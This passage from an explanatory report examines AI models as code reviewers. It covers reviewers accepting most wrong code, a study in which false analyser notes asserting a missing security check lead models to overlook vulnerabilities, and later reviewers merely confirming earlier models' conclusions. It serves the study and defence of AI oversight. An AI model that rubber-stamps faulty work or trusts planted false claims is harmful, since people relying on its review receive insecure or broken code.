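Besides voting among programs, Cuadron and Gupta tested asking one model to approve another's work. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 pieces of code from the chains. All ten models had written some of the code, and half of the pieces were wrong. Seven models, including all four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. No reviewer's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code.

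A company that added a GPT reviewer after a Claude reviewer would therefore catch many mistakes that Claude had accepted. Most of that apparent gain would come from GPT objecting more readily, which would also lead it to reject more good code. Song's comparison of pairs has the same weakness, because it counts the errors that two reviewers find together but not their combined false alarms. These errors were failures to do what the request asked, not security flaws, and a reviewer that can run the code may do better.

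### Adding a static analyser

A static analyser might complement a model better than a second model would, because it works from written rules and should miss flaws for different reasons. Products such as GitHub's coding agent already combine a model with static analysis. How well the combination works depends partly on how the model handles the analyser's output, especially when that output is wrong.

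Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this in October on pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions. They wrote a simple analyser that lists each risky operation in a function, the checks that protect it and any that seem to be missing. They then gave models the same functions with different notes. Some notes were true, some were *false assurances* that a vulnerable function had the check it lacked, and some were *false alarms* that a repaired function still lacked it. One false assurance was that line 12 checked a number, when it only returned an error value. They ran 16,572 audits using 11 model set-ups from four Chinese developers.

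True notes hardly helped. Showing everything the analyser had found raised accuracy by about two percentage points, which could be chance. The effects of false notes varied widely with their content. The table gives the results for DeepSeek's model with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

| Functions | Correct with true notes | Correct with false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, with a false assurance | 75% | 64% |
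| Repaired, with a false alarm | 67% | 79% |

False alarms seem to have led the model to look for the check and find it, while false assurances led it to stop looking. Its answers disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao then fixed their hypothesis in advance and repeated the test on seven newer models. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 set-ups.

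The DeepSeek model could usually have spotted the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it only to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

This suggests checking the tool's claims in a separate step and showing the reviewer which ones the code contradicts. On 300 new pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. For a Qwen model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. Rewording the notes as claims to verify initially produced a gain of 18 points, but on new functions the gain was eight points and not statistically significant.

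The notes were fabricated, the models saw one function at a time, and none of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Liu and Gao also tested explicit claims that a check exists, not scans that report nothing. Still, if a tool noted that the shop's invoice page "checks the user's access" because it requires a login, the reviewing model might accept this and never check whether the user owns the invoice. Having the model review the code before it receives the tool's output, and keeping the findings of both, would avoid this particular problem.

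The same caution probably applies when the earlier opinion comes from another model. Song describes a small, informal pilot in which several reviewers worked in sequence and could see the earlier conclusions, and the later reviewers only confirmed them. Still, reviewers who read the code separately are clearly closer to independent than those who read each other's reports.

Evidence from running the program may be more useful than an analyser's notes, because it can give a model information that it did not get from reading the code. In one of Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, an agent whose work failed a hidden test received only a message that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work. The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59% on average. Naming the failing test helped more. For two of the models, naming it once worked about as well as three rounds of saying only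 that the work had failed. With the repairs, the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had previously worked also rose by three to nine percentage points.
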